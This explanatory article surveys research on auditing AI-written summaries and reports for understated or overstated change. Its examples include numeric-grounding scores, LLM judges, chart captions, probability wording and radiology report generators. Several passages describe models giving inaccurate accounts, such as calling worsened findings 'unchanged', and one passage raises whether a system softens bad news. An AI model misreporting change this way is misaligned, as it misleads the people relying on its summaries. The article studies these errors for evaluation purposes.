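A program can check numbers quickly, but it only finds the kind of claim its rules describe. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of AI agents that explores a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. To score the reports, a program extracts every number from each sentence, list item or table row and searches for it in the sources cited there. A number found in those sources earns 1 point, one found only in other sources earns less, and one found in no source earns nothing. The average of these points is the report's "numeric grounding". On a 100-point scale, Nomad's reports on United Nations and World Health Organization documents scored 60.2, compared with 65.7 for OpenAI's o3-deep-research and 34.1 for the open-source tool GPT Researcher.

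The program defines a number as a sequence of digits, so it has nothing to check in "Infections were broadly stable." If the writer adds the correct figures and a citation, the score can reward the misleading sentence over a better one:

| Sentence, citing the hospital's report | Numeric grounding |
|---|---|
| "Infections were broadly stable." | No score |
| "Infections were broadly stable, at 62 compared with 40." | 100 |
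| "Infections rose 55%, from 40 to 62." | 67 |

The last sentence loses a third of its points because the hospital's report gives the two counts but not the percentage. It would score higher if the 55% appeared in the agents' notes. A developer who tuned a system to raise this score could accidentally teach it to leave out helpful calculations.

Jia and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether the cited sources supported each claim, and these scores sometimes differed sharply from those for numeric grounding. For reports on AI research papers, Nomad and o3-deep-research scored 65.9 and 64.7 on numeric grounding but 45.5 and 82.4 on claim support, so correct numbers are weak evidence that the sentences containing them are right.

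Rules can miss errors even when the error is in a number. Panda created faulty versions of the accounts of 43 large US companies by changing one figure in each version by 0.5% to 20%. A program with 15 accounting rules raised no false alarms, but it found only 52.8% of the errors. At its strictest setting, the size of the error made little difference, because the program caught a 0.5% error in a figure that its rules covered but missed a 20% error in one that they didn't. It found every mismatch between financial statements, but only 14.2% of the errors in comparisons between years, which are the closest to the changes that a summary describes. With 30 rules, it found every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts.

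Language models had more trouble with false alarms than with missed errors. Panda tested 14 of them on 62 faulty and 43 correct sets of accounts, and nine models flagged at least 95% of the correct sets. Their arithmetic was often right. In 39 of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, the figures really didn't add up, because the accounts left out some items. For Cisco, it added cash, money owed by customers and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then flagged the mismatch with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion was in assets that the simplified accounts didn't list.

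Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors without a false alarm, partly because changing a figure by 0.5% had left stray decimals in accounts that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded these away, the model found 79% of the errors. All 14 models are older than today's best, and all used a single checklist that may have encouraged false alarms. Anyone testing a model as a judge of change words can still learn from the design. The test needs many correct phrases, because a judge that flags everything will find every understatement, and the faulty phrases shouldn't stand out for some unrelated reason.

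Asking a judge model several narrow questions can work better than asking for one overall opinion. In *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 30 questions about whether a summary is faithful to its source. A judge model scored each summary from 1 to 10 on every question, and a small network trained on English examples turned the scores into a verdict. On news summaries in eight other languages, with Alibaba's Qwen3-235B as the judge, this method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 70.1% for a single direct question. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faithful summaries and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing scores 50%.

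The 30 questions cover exaggeration much better than understatement. Two ask about figures that differ from the source or contradict it. One asks whether the summary exaggerates "the strength, scope, or certainty" of a finding or trend, and another asks whether words for probabilities and frequencies match the source in magnitude. None asks whether the summary understates a change. A general question about distorted details might catch "broadly stable", but the method averages its score with five others, so raising it from 1 to 10 would raise the average by only 1.5.

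An auditor could fix this by adding two questions, one about changes the summary understates and one about changes it overstates, and keeping their scores separate. The judge should also get the computed change and the word's range, so that it doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Sheth and colleagues found that scoring each group of questions separately improved accuracy by about one to two points over scoring all 30 at once.

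Human readers are an uncertain standard because they can disagree about where the errors are. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) measured how well two groups of people agreed when marking errors in the same texts. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if each group marked most of what the other did. The score was between 0.28 and 0.34 when the marks only had to overlap, and between 0.11 and 0.20 when the groups also had to choose the same type of error. None of the language models in the study scored as high. Oddly, telling the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

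Translation checkers do little better. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement between rounds of human marking never exceeded 0.36. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues found in *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) that language models agreed only moderately with skilled human annotators, but made mistakes about as often as skilled crowdworkers and cost much less.

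Annotators in these studies had to both find and classify the errors. An audit can split the work. A model or a person finds the change words and links them to measures, code does the arithmetic and looks up the ranges, and people review a sample and settle disputed cases. Reviewers who are given a marked word, two values and a range have less to disagree about, though these studies didn't test that arrangement.

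General error categories also lose information that the audit needs. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three researchers labelled each error as an incorrect fact, not checkable, misleading or other. Both "broadly stable, at 62 compared with 40" and "infections exploded, from 40 to 41" would probably count as misleading, so the totals wouldn't show whether a system tends to understate or overstate changes.

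### Testing a whole system

To find out whether a system tends to understate change, a tester needs more than one bad summary. The tester should take a random sample of the documents people give the system and check every word in the summaries that describes a change. A system can overstate a change of zero but can't understate it, so a sample full of flat figures will make the system look prone to exaggeration. The tester should therefore report small and large changes separately.

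A check that starts from the words in a summary also misses any change the summary left out. To find these omissions, the tester can list the changes in each source that are large enough to matter and count how many the summary didn't mention. Auditing human-written summaries of the same documents also helps, since people may understate changes just as often.

Suppose the audit covers 200 change words and finds 30 understatements, 12 overstatements and 158 supported phrases. The tester has set aside undecidable phrases and wrong directions and will report them separately. The error rate is 21%, but it would also be 21% if there were 21 errors in each direction. The net lean shows the difference. It is the number of understatements minus the number of overstatements, divided by the number of change words:

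(30 − 12) ÷ 200 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points towards understatement

A system with 18 understatements and no overstatements would have the same net lean, so the tester should always report both counts as well.

A sign test shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the 42 errors would split like 42 coin tosses. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

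*p* = 2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 12)] ÷ 2⁴² ≈ 0.008

where C(42, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 42 errors. A *p* of about 0.01 is fairly strong evidence of a lean. With half as many change words and the same proportions, the split would be 15 to 6 and *p* would be 0.08, so a sample of 100 could easily miss a lean of this size. The approximate 95% interval for the net lean in the full sample is

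0.09 ± 1.96 × √[(0.15 + 0.06 − 0.09²) ÷ 200]

or about 3 to 15 percentage points.

These results depend on the graders' verdicts, so two people should grade at least part of the sample independently. Raw agreement can mislead when most phrases are supported. If both graders used the verdicts in the proportions above but assigned them at random, they would still agree 65% of the time (0.79² + 0.15² + 0.06²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could take. If the graders agreed on 85% of phrases, kappa would be (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57. The tester should also check which way the disagreements run. If one grader recorded most of the understatements, the apparent lean may come from that grader rather than from the summaries.

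The sign test and the interval both assume that the 200 change words are independent, but they rarely are. A summary that describes one change mildly may well describe the next one mildly too, and one misread table can cause errors in every phrase based on it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) addresses the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage. Answers about a passage count as a single observation if they always rise and fall together, and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

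The design effect measures how much the grouping inflates the variance. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the formula as 1 + ρ(*n̄* − 1), where *n̄* is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. The interval widens by the square root of the design effect. With ρ at 0.3, the same 30 understatements and 12 overstatements could mean quite different things:

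| Source of the 200 change words | Design effect | 95% interval for the net lean |
|---|---|---|
| 200 documents, 1 word each | 1.0 | 3 to 15 points |
| 50 documents, 4 words each | 1.9 | 0.4 to 18 points |
| 20 documents, 10 words each | 3.7 | −3 to 21 points |

With 20 documents, the audit no longer shows a lean, so adding documents is better than taking more words from each one.

In practice the tester doesn't know ρ and can use a cluster bootstrap instead. A program draws whole documents at random from the sample, allowing repeats, until it has the original number. It calculates the net lean, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, includes a function for this. The method needs a reasonable number of documents. *GYROval* cites a guideline of about 50 groups for clustered error estimates and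 warns that with 11 to 20, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal curve, clustered or not, for fewer than a few hundred data points. By that standard, 200 change words is borderline, and a barely significant result deserves little weight.

### Swapping the periods

A system that leans towards understatement might use mild words for every change, or it might soften only bad news. The hospital summary can't show which, because all four of its measures got worse. The tester can find out by swapping the two periods and asking for a new summary. Infections then fall from 62 to 40, which is good news, but the log ratio keeps its size, so the word table still rules out "broadly stable". If the system calls infections "broadly stable" both times, it probably uses mild words for every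 change. If it calls the rise "broadly stable" and the fall "sharp", it may be softening only bad news.

It may also follow the arithmetic. The fall is a smaller percentage than the rise, so a system that picks its words by percentage might describe the fall more mildly whether it was good or bad. The test should therefore include measures for which a rise is good, such as vaccinations:

| Measure | Original order | Swapped order |
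|---|---|---|
| Infections | 40 to 62, bad news | 62 to 40, good news |
| Vaccinations | 40 to 62, good news | 62 to 40, bad news |

A system that softens falls will understate the right-hand column, and one that softens bad news will understate the top left and bottom right.

The rest of the document has to match the new order. If the original attributes the rise in infections to an outbreak in May, the swapped version needs a different explanation or none. The tester also has to recalculate every percentage and redraw every chart. Well-known figures are a poor choice because the model may have learned the real ones in training. A model's wording also varies between runs, so several summaries of each version are better than one.

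Each pair of versions has the same measure and the same size of change, so the tester can compare them directly. Suppose there are 100 documents with one change each, half of them about measures for which a rise is good:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Understated only as bad news | 18 |
| Understated only as good news | 7 |
| Understated both times | 10 |
| Understated neither time | 65 |

The system understated the bad news in 28 pairs and the good news in 17. In 25 pairs it understated only one of the two, the bad news in 18 and the good news in 7. A sign test on those 25 pairs gives a *p* of about 0.04, which is moderate evidence that the system softens bad news more than good. The 17 understatements of good news suggest that it also tends to choose mild words in general.

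## Errors when models put numbers into words

Since at least 2023, researchers have counted the wrong words models use for changes in data. Most did not record whether the word made the change sound too small or too large, so their counts show how often models misjudge size but not whether they tend to understate or overstate it. Experiments in which a model picks one word for one known number give better evidence of any such tendency, but they test words for probability, not change.

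### Chart captions

Tang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (*VisText*, 2023) trained small language models to write captions for simple bar, line and area charts. They split 176 captions from one model into 375 statements and sorted the mistakes into types. A "stability error" was a statement that got the size or steadiness of a trend wrong, such as "rapidly" for a slow change or "steadily" for an erratic one. They found four stability errors, about 1% of the statements. In their example, the model wrote that sales growth at Sam's Club, an American retail chain, had been "steadily decreasing", although it had also risen at times.

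That 1% makes the problem look smaller than it was. Only 194 of the 375 statements described trends or patterns, and a statement that doesn't mention size or steadiness can't contain this error. The category also excludes understatements such as calling a large rise "stable", which would count as direction errors because *VisText* treats "stable" as a direction, alongside "increasing" and "decreasing". The published counts don't show how many of the 32 direction errors were of this kind, or how many of the four stability errors were understatements rather than overstatements.

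In *Do LVLMs Understand Charts?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) counted errors on a larger scale. Their collection, CHOCOLATE, contains 1,187 captions from six systems, including Google's Bard and GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. Seven crowdworkers who had passed qualifying tests marked the errors and found at least one in just over half of the 5,323 sentences. They agreed fairly well on whether a sentence was factual, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.63. This figure doesn't measure their agreement on the type of error.

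CHOCOLATE defines a "magnitude error" as a wrong description of how large or variable a trend is. The example that workers saw was an overstatement, in which a caption described voter turnout as "sharply decreasing" although the chart showed a gentler decline. Workers who learned the category from that example might notice exaggeration more readily than understatement, and the counts don't separate the two.

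Magnitude errors were rare as a share of all sentences, but Huang and colleagues realised that this was because the captions seldom mentioned size. They took 30 captions from each system for each of two chart collections and looked only at the sentences that did:

| System | Sentences about size | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 23 | 6 |
| Bard | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-4, working from a table that another program extracted from the chart | 10 | 0 |
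| Three smaller models trained to caption charts | 9 | 6 |

Altogether, 16 of the 60 sentences (27%) were wrong. With so few sentences, GPT-4V's true error rate could be from about 13% to 46%. These systems are long out of date, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Counting errors per sentence can still mislead, because a system that rarely mentions size will make few magnitude errors per sentence, however badly it chooses its words.

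Huang and colleagues also built ChartVE, an automatic checker that scores how well a chart supports a caption. They compared its scores with human judgements using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For captions from GPT-4V and Bard, ChartVE reached only 0.178, the best result of the nine methods they tried. Bard's own judgements scored −0.014.

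ChartVE is likely to be especially weak at judging words for the size of a change because of how its developers trained it. They made false captions by swapping numbers or labels, replacing words such as "increase" with their opposites, and pairing charts with captions from other charts. None of these methods changes only the degree of a trend, so the training data had no false captions that replaced "soared" with "edged up".

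### Summaries written from the data

A model that captions a chart image may misjudge a change because it misread the picture. *ChartInsighter* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving models the data table and the code that defines the chart. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 70B each summarised 20 line charts, producing 80 summaries with 1,083 sentences and 199 errors. Four of the researchers classified the errors separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed.

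Only three errors, or 1.5%, were stability errors. This category covers both erratic trends described as stable and stable trends described as erratic, and the published figure doesn't separate them. Another 18 errors, or 9.1%, were exaggerations, in which a summary used words like "significant" for minor fluctuations. No category covers the opposite mistake, a large change described too mildly. Some understatements may be among the 44 cases of "detail omission", in which a summary gave the overall trend but left out important peaks or turning points.

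The summaries may contain understatements as well as the 18 overstatements. The researchers drew up their categories after reading the summaries, so mild wording can't have struck them as a common fault. But readers are more likely to notice "significant" used for a small change than "rose" used for a large one. An audit that checked every change word against a word table would not depend on what readers notice.

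The count also depends on what "minor" means. Wang and colleagues compared each fluctuation with the rest of its line and with the other lines on the chart. Suppose one company's sales fall from 100 to 10 while another's fall from 5,000 to 4,000. On a shared chart, the smaller company's fall is barely visible, although it lost 90% of its sales. By this standard, calling the fall "sharp" could count as exaggeration, but it would fit a word table based on log ratios.

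Company reports are closer to what a manager might ask a model to summarise. Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, used management's discussion of the year's results from 1,000 annual reports by US companies. They tested five models but focused on Claude 2 and GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 and Cohere's model mostly failed at the task. They checked the summaries' numbers by hand and found errors about 5% of the time. One type of error was "context mismatch", in which a summary loses the connection between a number and the words it belongs with.

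This scheme classifies errors in numbers, so it can't separate understatement from overstatement in words. It also can't check sentences without numbers. For example, GPT-4 reported "an increase in net income and net sales" when, according to the source, net income had risen 40%, from $57.8 million to $80.9 million, and net sales 15.4%. "Increase" is accurate for both, and a word table would allow it, but the reader can't tell that profit grew more than twice as fast as sales. Cao and colleagues judged that the sentence kept the original's whole meaning. GPT-4 wrote many sentences like this. Its summaries averaged about 6 numbers in 420 words, while Claude 2.1's averaged about 12 in 230.

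*CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) tested models' descriptions of figures from 11 fields, including crime, farming and road injuries. Each model received the figures, their units and a line chart. A language model then picked out any mean, maximum or minimum in each description, and the researchers counted it as correct if it was within 5% of the true value. GPT-4o's maximums and minimums were correct more than 99% of the time, and its means 92% of the time.

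The test doesn't score words that describe change, so it can't show whether models tend to understate or overstate it. Zhou and colleagues did check descriptions of trends in one part of the project. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write captions using precalculated main statistics, then checked about 2,900 of the captions against the data by hand and found more than 98% correct. That suggests outright mistakes about trends are rare when a model has the right figures, though a checker looking for factual errors might well accept "rose slightly" for a rise of 55%.

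### Choosing a word for a known number

Words for probability allow a cleaner test because experts roughly agree on the number each one stands for. "Likely" and "very unlikely" describe certainty rather than change, but in both tasks the model has a number and must choose from words that run from weak to strong.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) tested how well GPT-4 chooses words of probability to match numbers. One question listed the heights of 20 specimens, 12 of which were below 99, and asked whether the next specimen's height was "almost certainly", "likely", "maybe", "unlikely" or "almost certainly not" below 99. Across many such questions, GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent. One measure checked that its wording never moved the wrong way as the questions called for more confidence. GPT-4 scored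 almost perfectly on this, but only because it kept giving the same answer. Its score dropped steeply on a measure that didn't accept such repetition.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a much larger test on nine models. They paired ten probabilities, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of certainty. For each of the 100 combinations, the model saw 100 simulated estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12. It then chose one of seven phrases for the probability, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimates were. They set the task in six contexts, including floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations. They used ten settings for the randomness of the model's output and repeated every prompt ten times, for a total of 60,000 prompts per model.

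They scored the models in two ways. Consistency is the share of repeated answers that matched. The calibration score measures whether higher probabilities got stronger phrases. To calculate it, the researchers compared pairs of probabilities that had received different phrases and found the share in which the higher probability had the stronger phrase. They then multiplied this share by ln *k* ÷ ln 7, where *k* is the number of phrases the model used. A model that used only three of the seven phrases could therefore score no more than 0.56. The results for likelihood were:

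| Model | Consistency | Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.96 | 0.18 |

The bottom rows show why consistency alone is a poor measure, since a model can be perfectly consistent by giving the same answer to everything. The calibration score is also limited. It measures only whether phrases are in the right order, so it would not penalize a model that always chose a phrase one step too strong.

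Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured the size of the errors by comparing each probability with the middle of the range that experts assign to the chosen phrase. Some error is unavoidable because seven phrases can't match ten probabilities exactly. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average, while seven of the other models were off by 24 to 41 points. A model that always answered "about as likely as not" would be off by about 25 points, so most of these seven models did no better, and some did much worse.

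All nine models tended to overstate likelihood, for example by calling an even chance "likely", though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point. This is the clearest evidence in any of these experiments that the errors run in one direction, and it runs against the idea that models generally soften what they report. But it concerns likelihood, not the size of a change, and a model could overstate the chance of a flood and still call a 55% rise in infections "broadly stable". The published averages also combine contexts involving good news and bad news. The stakes made no consistent difference to the calibration scores.

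The models did worse at describing how certain the estimates were. None scored above 0.40, and all relied on a few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain" and "somewhat uncertain". The test may partly explain this, because the simulated estimates varied little in how spread out they were. For an event with a 50% probability, their standard deviation ranged only from about 7 percentage points to less than 2, and a careful person might describe that whole range with one or two phrases. When the researchers scored the answers against the variance of the estimates instead, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The researchers also acknowledge that moderate wording may sometimes be appropriate caution, which their score penalises.

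Models may have the same habit with words for the size of a change. If so, a model that called every change "moderate" would overstate small changes and understate large ones. Whether it overstated or understated change on average would depend on the documents people gave it, which is another reason for testers to report small and large changes separately.

### From words back to numbers

Tabach ran 6,620 trials in which Claude Haiku 4.5 turned degree words into shares of time. In 600 of them, the model was given no current share, and the median was 50% for "slightly" and for each of three other mild words. Another 6,000 trials gave a current share between 0% and 89%, and the last 20 asked for an exact number. The model set the exact number correctly in all 20, so it could follow a precise instruction, and the differences between words came from how it interpreted them.

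When the current share was 0% or 5%, strong words such as "substantially" led to shares about 40 points higher than weak ones did. At 50%, the gap was only 5 points. Some narrowing makes sense, since a share can't rise above 100%. But at 89%, the order partly reversed. "Slightly" still produced a small increase in every run, while "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" each produced no change in all 30 runs. The explanation in the model's output was usually that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Drastically" mostly raised the share to about 91%.

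These results don't show how the model would describe a change it had been given. A person might give "slightly" and "somewhat" the same number when asked, yet always write "slightly" for a 2% rise. Tabach tested no people, so English readers may distinguish these words no better than the model does. The experiment covers only increases, and it can't separate understatement from overstatement because it has no correct number for any word.

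Tang, Shen and Kejriwal asked models to turn 17 probability words into numbers and compared the answers with those of 123 people. GPT-3.5's answers differed from the human ones on 11 of the words, and those of GPT-4, the more capable model, differed on 12. GPT-4's median matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", but was 15 percentage points away for "likely".

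### Reading, calculating and choosing the word

A model can describe a change with the wrong word because it misread the figures, miscalculated the change, or chose a poor word for a change it had calculated correctly. Better access to the data helps with misreading, and code helps with calculation, but neither helps with word choice, such as deciding when to call a figure "stable".

In Huang and colleagues' sample, GPT-4V misstated values far more often when it had to read them from a chart's axes. It got 17 of 42 statements about values wrong on a collection of such charts, compared with 10 of 122 on charts from the Pew Research Center, which usually have the values printed on them. Its descriptions of size did not improve similarly, with 4 of 17 wrong on the first collection and 2 of 6 on Pew's charts. These counts of size descriptions are too small to rule out an improvement, and the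 charts differed in other ways.

The system that worked from an extracted table had the opposite problem. Its extraction program often misread the chart, and about half of its captions' statements about values were wrong, but all ten of their statements about size were right. A table can get many individual values wrong and still preserve the general shape of a trend, which may explain this, but it could also be luck. If the six errors in GPT-4V's 23 sentences had fallen at random among the two systems' 33 sentences, all six would have landed in GPT-4V's sentences about 9% of the time.

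Models can misread data even in plain text, because they have to find the figure for the right date. Zhou and colleagues gave models six values, the date of the first one and a later date, and asked them to pick the value for the later date from several options. GPT-5.1 was right 47% of the time. This result exaggerates how often such errors happen in practice, because the researchers had removed the questions that another model answered correctly. Still, a word that looks badly chosen in a summary may accurately describe the change between the wrong pair of dates.

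Calculation errors are easier to remove. Zhou and colleagues had one small model, QwenVL, write code for its calculations, and the share of means it calculated correctly rose from 50% to 98%. The score for its captions' similarity to human-edited captions barely rose, from 0.638 to 0.643. A single wrong adverb may hardly affect such a score, so this is weak evidence about words that describe change. But the result suggests that correcting a model's arithmetic won't automatically correct the sentences around the numbers.

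The most direct evidence about word choice comes from a second version of the probability test. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues told the models the exact probability, so they didn't have to work it out from 100 estimates. No model's calibration improved, and calibration got slightly worse for several of the smaller models. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is turning a known number into words.

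That conclusion is convincing for the small models. GPT-5.4 had almost no room to improve on likelihood, so the test can't show where its remaining errors come from, and GPT-5.4 is older than today's strongest models. The step that the test removed was also easy, because 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12 are all plainly low. Describing a change in a long report means finding two figures and dividing one by the other, so reading and calculation could cause a larger share of the errors in real summaries.

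A tester could separate the causes by asking for the hospital summary three times, giving the model first the whole report, then only the infection counts for the two quarters (40 and 62), and finally those counts plus the calculated rise of 55%. If "broadly stable" appears only when the model gets the whole report, the model probably failed to find or use the right figures. If the phrase disappears only when the model gets the percentage, calculation is the likely cause. If the model still writes "broadly stable" when given the percentage, the problem is its choice of words.

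## "Unchanged" in machine-written radiology reports

Follow-up scans are useful for finding understatement because the radiologist has to state how each finding has changed since the earlier scan. A finding is anything abnormal on the scan, such as a tumour or a patch of fluid, and it can be new, worse, better, stable or gone. Radiologists call these differences interval change. Researchers can ask a model to report on the same scans and compare its wording with the radiologist's. The model understates the change if, for example, it writes "unchanged" about a tumour that the radiologist called larger.

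These categories don't record the size of a change. "Slightly larger" and "twice as large" both count as worse, so the test detects only the crudest understatement, reporting no change where there was one. The limits of "stable" are also uncertain. In cancer trials, "stable disease" allows almost 20% growth, and radiologists disagree about what is stable outside trials too. For *CheXTemporal* (Prakash, Gao and colleagues, 2026), radiologists compared pairs of chest X-rays without seeing the reports, and a second radiologist then labeled some of the pairs again. The two chose the same category in 54.8% of 305 cases, and 78% of their disagreements were about whether a finding was stable or had changed. A machine-written report that differs from one radiologist's report is therefore not necessarily wrong.

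### Seven report generators

*Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2026) compares seven programs that write chest X-ray reports. Its test collection, L-MIMIC, contains real follow-up reports from a public dataset. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled the findings in the radiologists' and the programs' reports as improved, unchanged or worsened.

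The researchers gave each program an F1 score for each label, a kind of average of precision (the share of the program's labels that were right) and recall (the share of the radiologists' labels that it reproduced). The scores for 1,755 test cases, as percentages, were:

| Program | Received earlier scan | No change | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen | No | 54.5 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| MedVersa | No | 52.2 | 12.0 | 17.3 |
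| L_R2Gen | Yes | 59.3 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| MLRG | Yes | 57.7 | 15.8 | 18.2 |
| HC-LLM | Yes | 62.2 | 15.6 | 8.5 |
| MAIRA-2 | Yes | 67.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Libra | Yes | 66.5 | 22.4 | 24.3 |

Every program did far better on "no change", but this doesn't by itself show that they all overuse the word "unchanged", because "no change" is also by far the most common label. It made up 59% of the labels in L-MIMIC, compared with 10% for "improved" and 11% for "worsened". Most of the rest concerned tubes and other devices, which the scores leave out. Without the devices, the shares are about 74%, 13% and 14%.

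Suppose a program ignored the scans and assigned labels at random in those proportions. Its precision and recall for each label would both equal that label's share, giving F1 scores of about 74, 13 and 14. The 60-point gap between "no change" and "worsened" would be wider than for any of the seven programs, even though the random program would use "unchanged" exactly as often as the radiologists do.

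Error counts would show whether a program overuses "unchanged". In 1,000 findings, the random program would call about 101 worsened findings unchanged and about 101 unchanged findings worsened. A program that overuses the word would wrongly report stability much more often than it wrongly reported a change. F1 can't show this, because a low score for "worsened" could mean that the program called those findings unchanged, called them improved or never mentioned them.

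R2Gen's scores are the most suspicious. It receives neither the earlier scan nor the earlier report, so every comparison it writes is invented, but it scored 54.5 on "no change". Its scores on the other two labels, 0.0 and 5.2, are well below the random program's. Omissions would lower all three scores, so they probably don't explain the pattern on their own.

Some of the gap may also come from the labelling. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B tends to choose "no change" when the wording is ambiguous, and they warn that a program that keeps writing "all findings remain unchanged" could score higher on that label. Measured against physicians' labels, Qwen2.5-32B had an F1 of 87% for "no change" and 72% for "worsened".

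### Missed worsening on brain scans

*Longitudinal Report Generation for Multimodal Brain MRI*, by Krish Patel and Peirong Liu of Johns Hopkins University, presents BrainDiff, a model that receives two MRI scans of a patient's brain and the report on the earlier scan, then writes the report on the later one. Patel and Liu first trained a baseline version on ordinary comparison reports, and it identified only 25.3% of worsened findings.

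They also tested models released by other developers, including MedGemma-1.5-4B, a small medical model from Google. They scored how well each model's report agreed with the radiologist's about change, from 0 to 1. At the hospital that supplied much of BrainDiff's training data, MedGemma scored 0.988 when the radiologist reported no change and 0.340 when the radiologist reported some change.

MedGemma found 1.2% of worsened findings at that hospital and 0.6% at a second one. Its score of 0.340 is much higher because patients with one changed finding usually have stable ones too, and those also earn credit. A program that copied the earlier report, with the change words removed, scored 0.988 and 0.351. MedGemma also almost never reported a change in patients who had none, so its errors ran heavily towards "no change". Some of these errors may be omissions, because the measure treats a report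 that leaves out the comparison the same as one that states "stable".

Other models reported change where there was none. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model from Alibaba, reported change more readily, and its agreement on unchanged patients was only 0.793 at the first hospital and 0.744 at the second. *TemMed-Bench* (2025) describes a pair of chest X-rays in which cloudy areas at the base of both lungs had not changed. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered correctly, but most of the other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered that the areas had changed. Differences in exposure and in how deeply the patient had breathed in may have caused these errors.

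*CT-∆Bench* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five medical models on pairs of chest CT scans, asking what had changed. Each model missed more than 98% of the items in the reference report, and at least 95% of the items it reported were not in the reference. Errors on this scale show that the models couldn't do the task, so they are weak evidence about whether the models favor reassuring words.

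### Scoring change instead of shared words

Researchers often score a generated report by how much of its content overlaps with the radiologist's. Patel and Liu tested this approach by having a language model rewrite each original report twice, once with a mistake about change and once as a faithful paraphrase. The version with the mistake scored higher in more than 99% of comparisons on RadGraph-XL F1, which compares the medical terms in two reports and the links between them.

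An invented example shows why. Suppose the radiologist wrote "The enhancing right frontal lesion is larger." Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the meaning but keeps six of the seven words. "The enhancing abnormality in the right frontal lobe has grown" preserves the meaning but keeps only four of the original words. RadGraph-XL has the same weakness, although it works with medical terms instead of every word. It tags "larger" as an observation about the lesion without recording that the word describes a change or the direction of that change.

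Patel and Liu's alternative, Rad-Δ, works in four steps:

1. It groups connected terms into findings, so that "enhancing", "lesion" and "larger" belong together.
2. It gives each finding a probability of being new, worsened, improved, stable, resolved or described without any comparison.
3. It pairs findings in the two reports by body part and wording.
4. It compares the probabilities within each pair, after merging "stable" and "no comparison" into one category.

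If *p* and *q* are the two sets of probabilities, the score for a pair is

1 − ½ × Σ|*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*|

Suppose Rad-Δ gives the radiologist's sentence a 95% probability of "worsened" and 5% of "no change". A model's sentence with those probabilities reversed scores 1 − ½ × (0.90 + 0.90) = 0.10. A paraphrase with probabilities of 90% and 10% scores 0.95, however few words it shares with the original. A change that appears in only one of the reports scores 0, so leaving it out can't raise a model's score. The report's score is the average over its findings.

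Patel and Liu tested Rad-Δ using the AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen good report above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5. For mistakes introduced by simple scripted edits, Rad-Δ scored 0.85 and 0.87 on two sets of brain reports, while no existing measure exceeded 0.73. It did much worse on mistakes written by a language model, scoring 0.56 and 0.66, though the existing measures all scored below 0.4. On chest X-ray reports, its labels agreed closely with radiologist-verified labels (kappa 0.89), and most of its errors were failures to detect worsening.

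Rad-Δ fixes the problem of shared words but still doesn't measure the size of a change. It counts both "slightly larger" and "markedly larger" as worsened, so a model could describe a tumour that had doubled as "slightly larger" and get full marks.

### Why a model might write "unchanged"

One proposed cause of understated change is that stable findings are so common in training reports. In the brain reports that Patel and Liu used to train Rad-Δ, 28.7% of the labelled observations were stable and 6.1% had worsened. This imbalance can lead a model to understate change even if its probabilities are accurate. Suppose each of 100 findings has a 70% chance of being stable and a 30% chance of having worsened. A model that always writes the most likely word will write "stable" 100 times and miss all 30 or so that worsened. Wang and colleagues also suspect this kind of imbalance and suggest showing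 models more examples of change during training, but they didn't test this.

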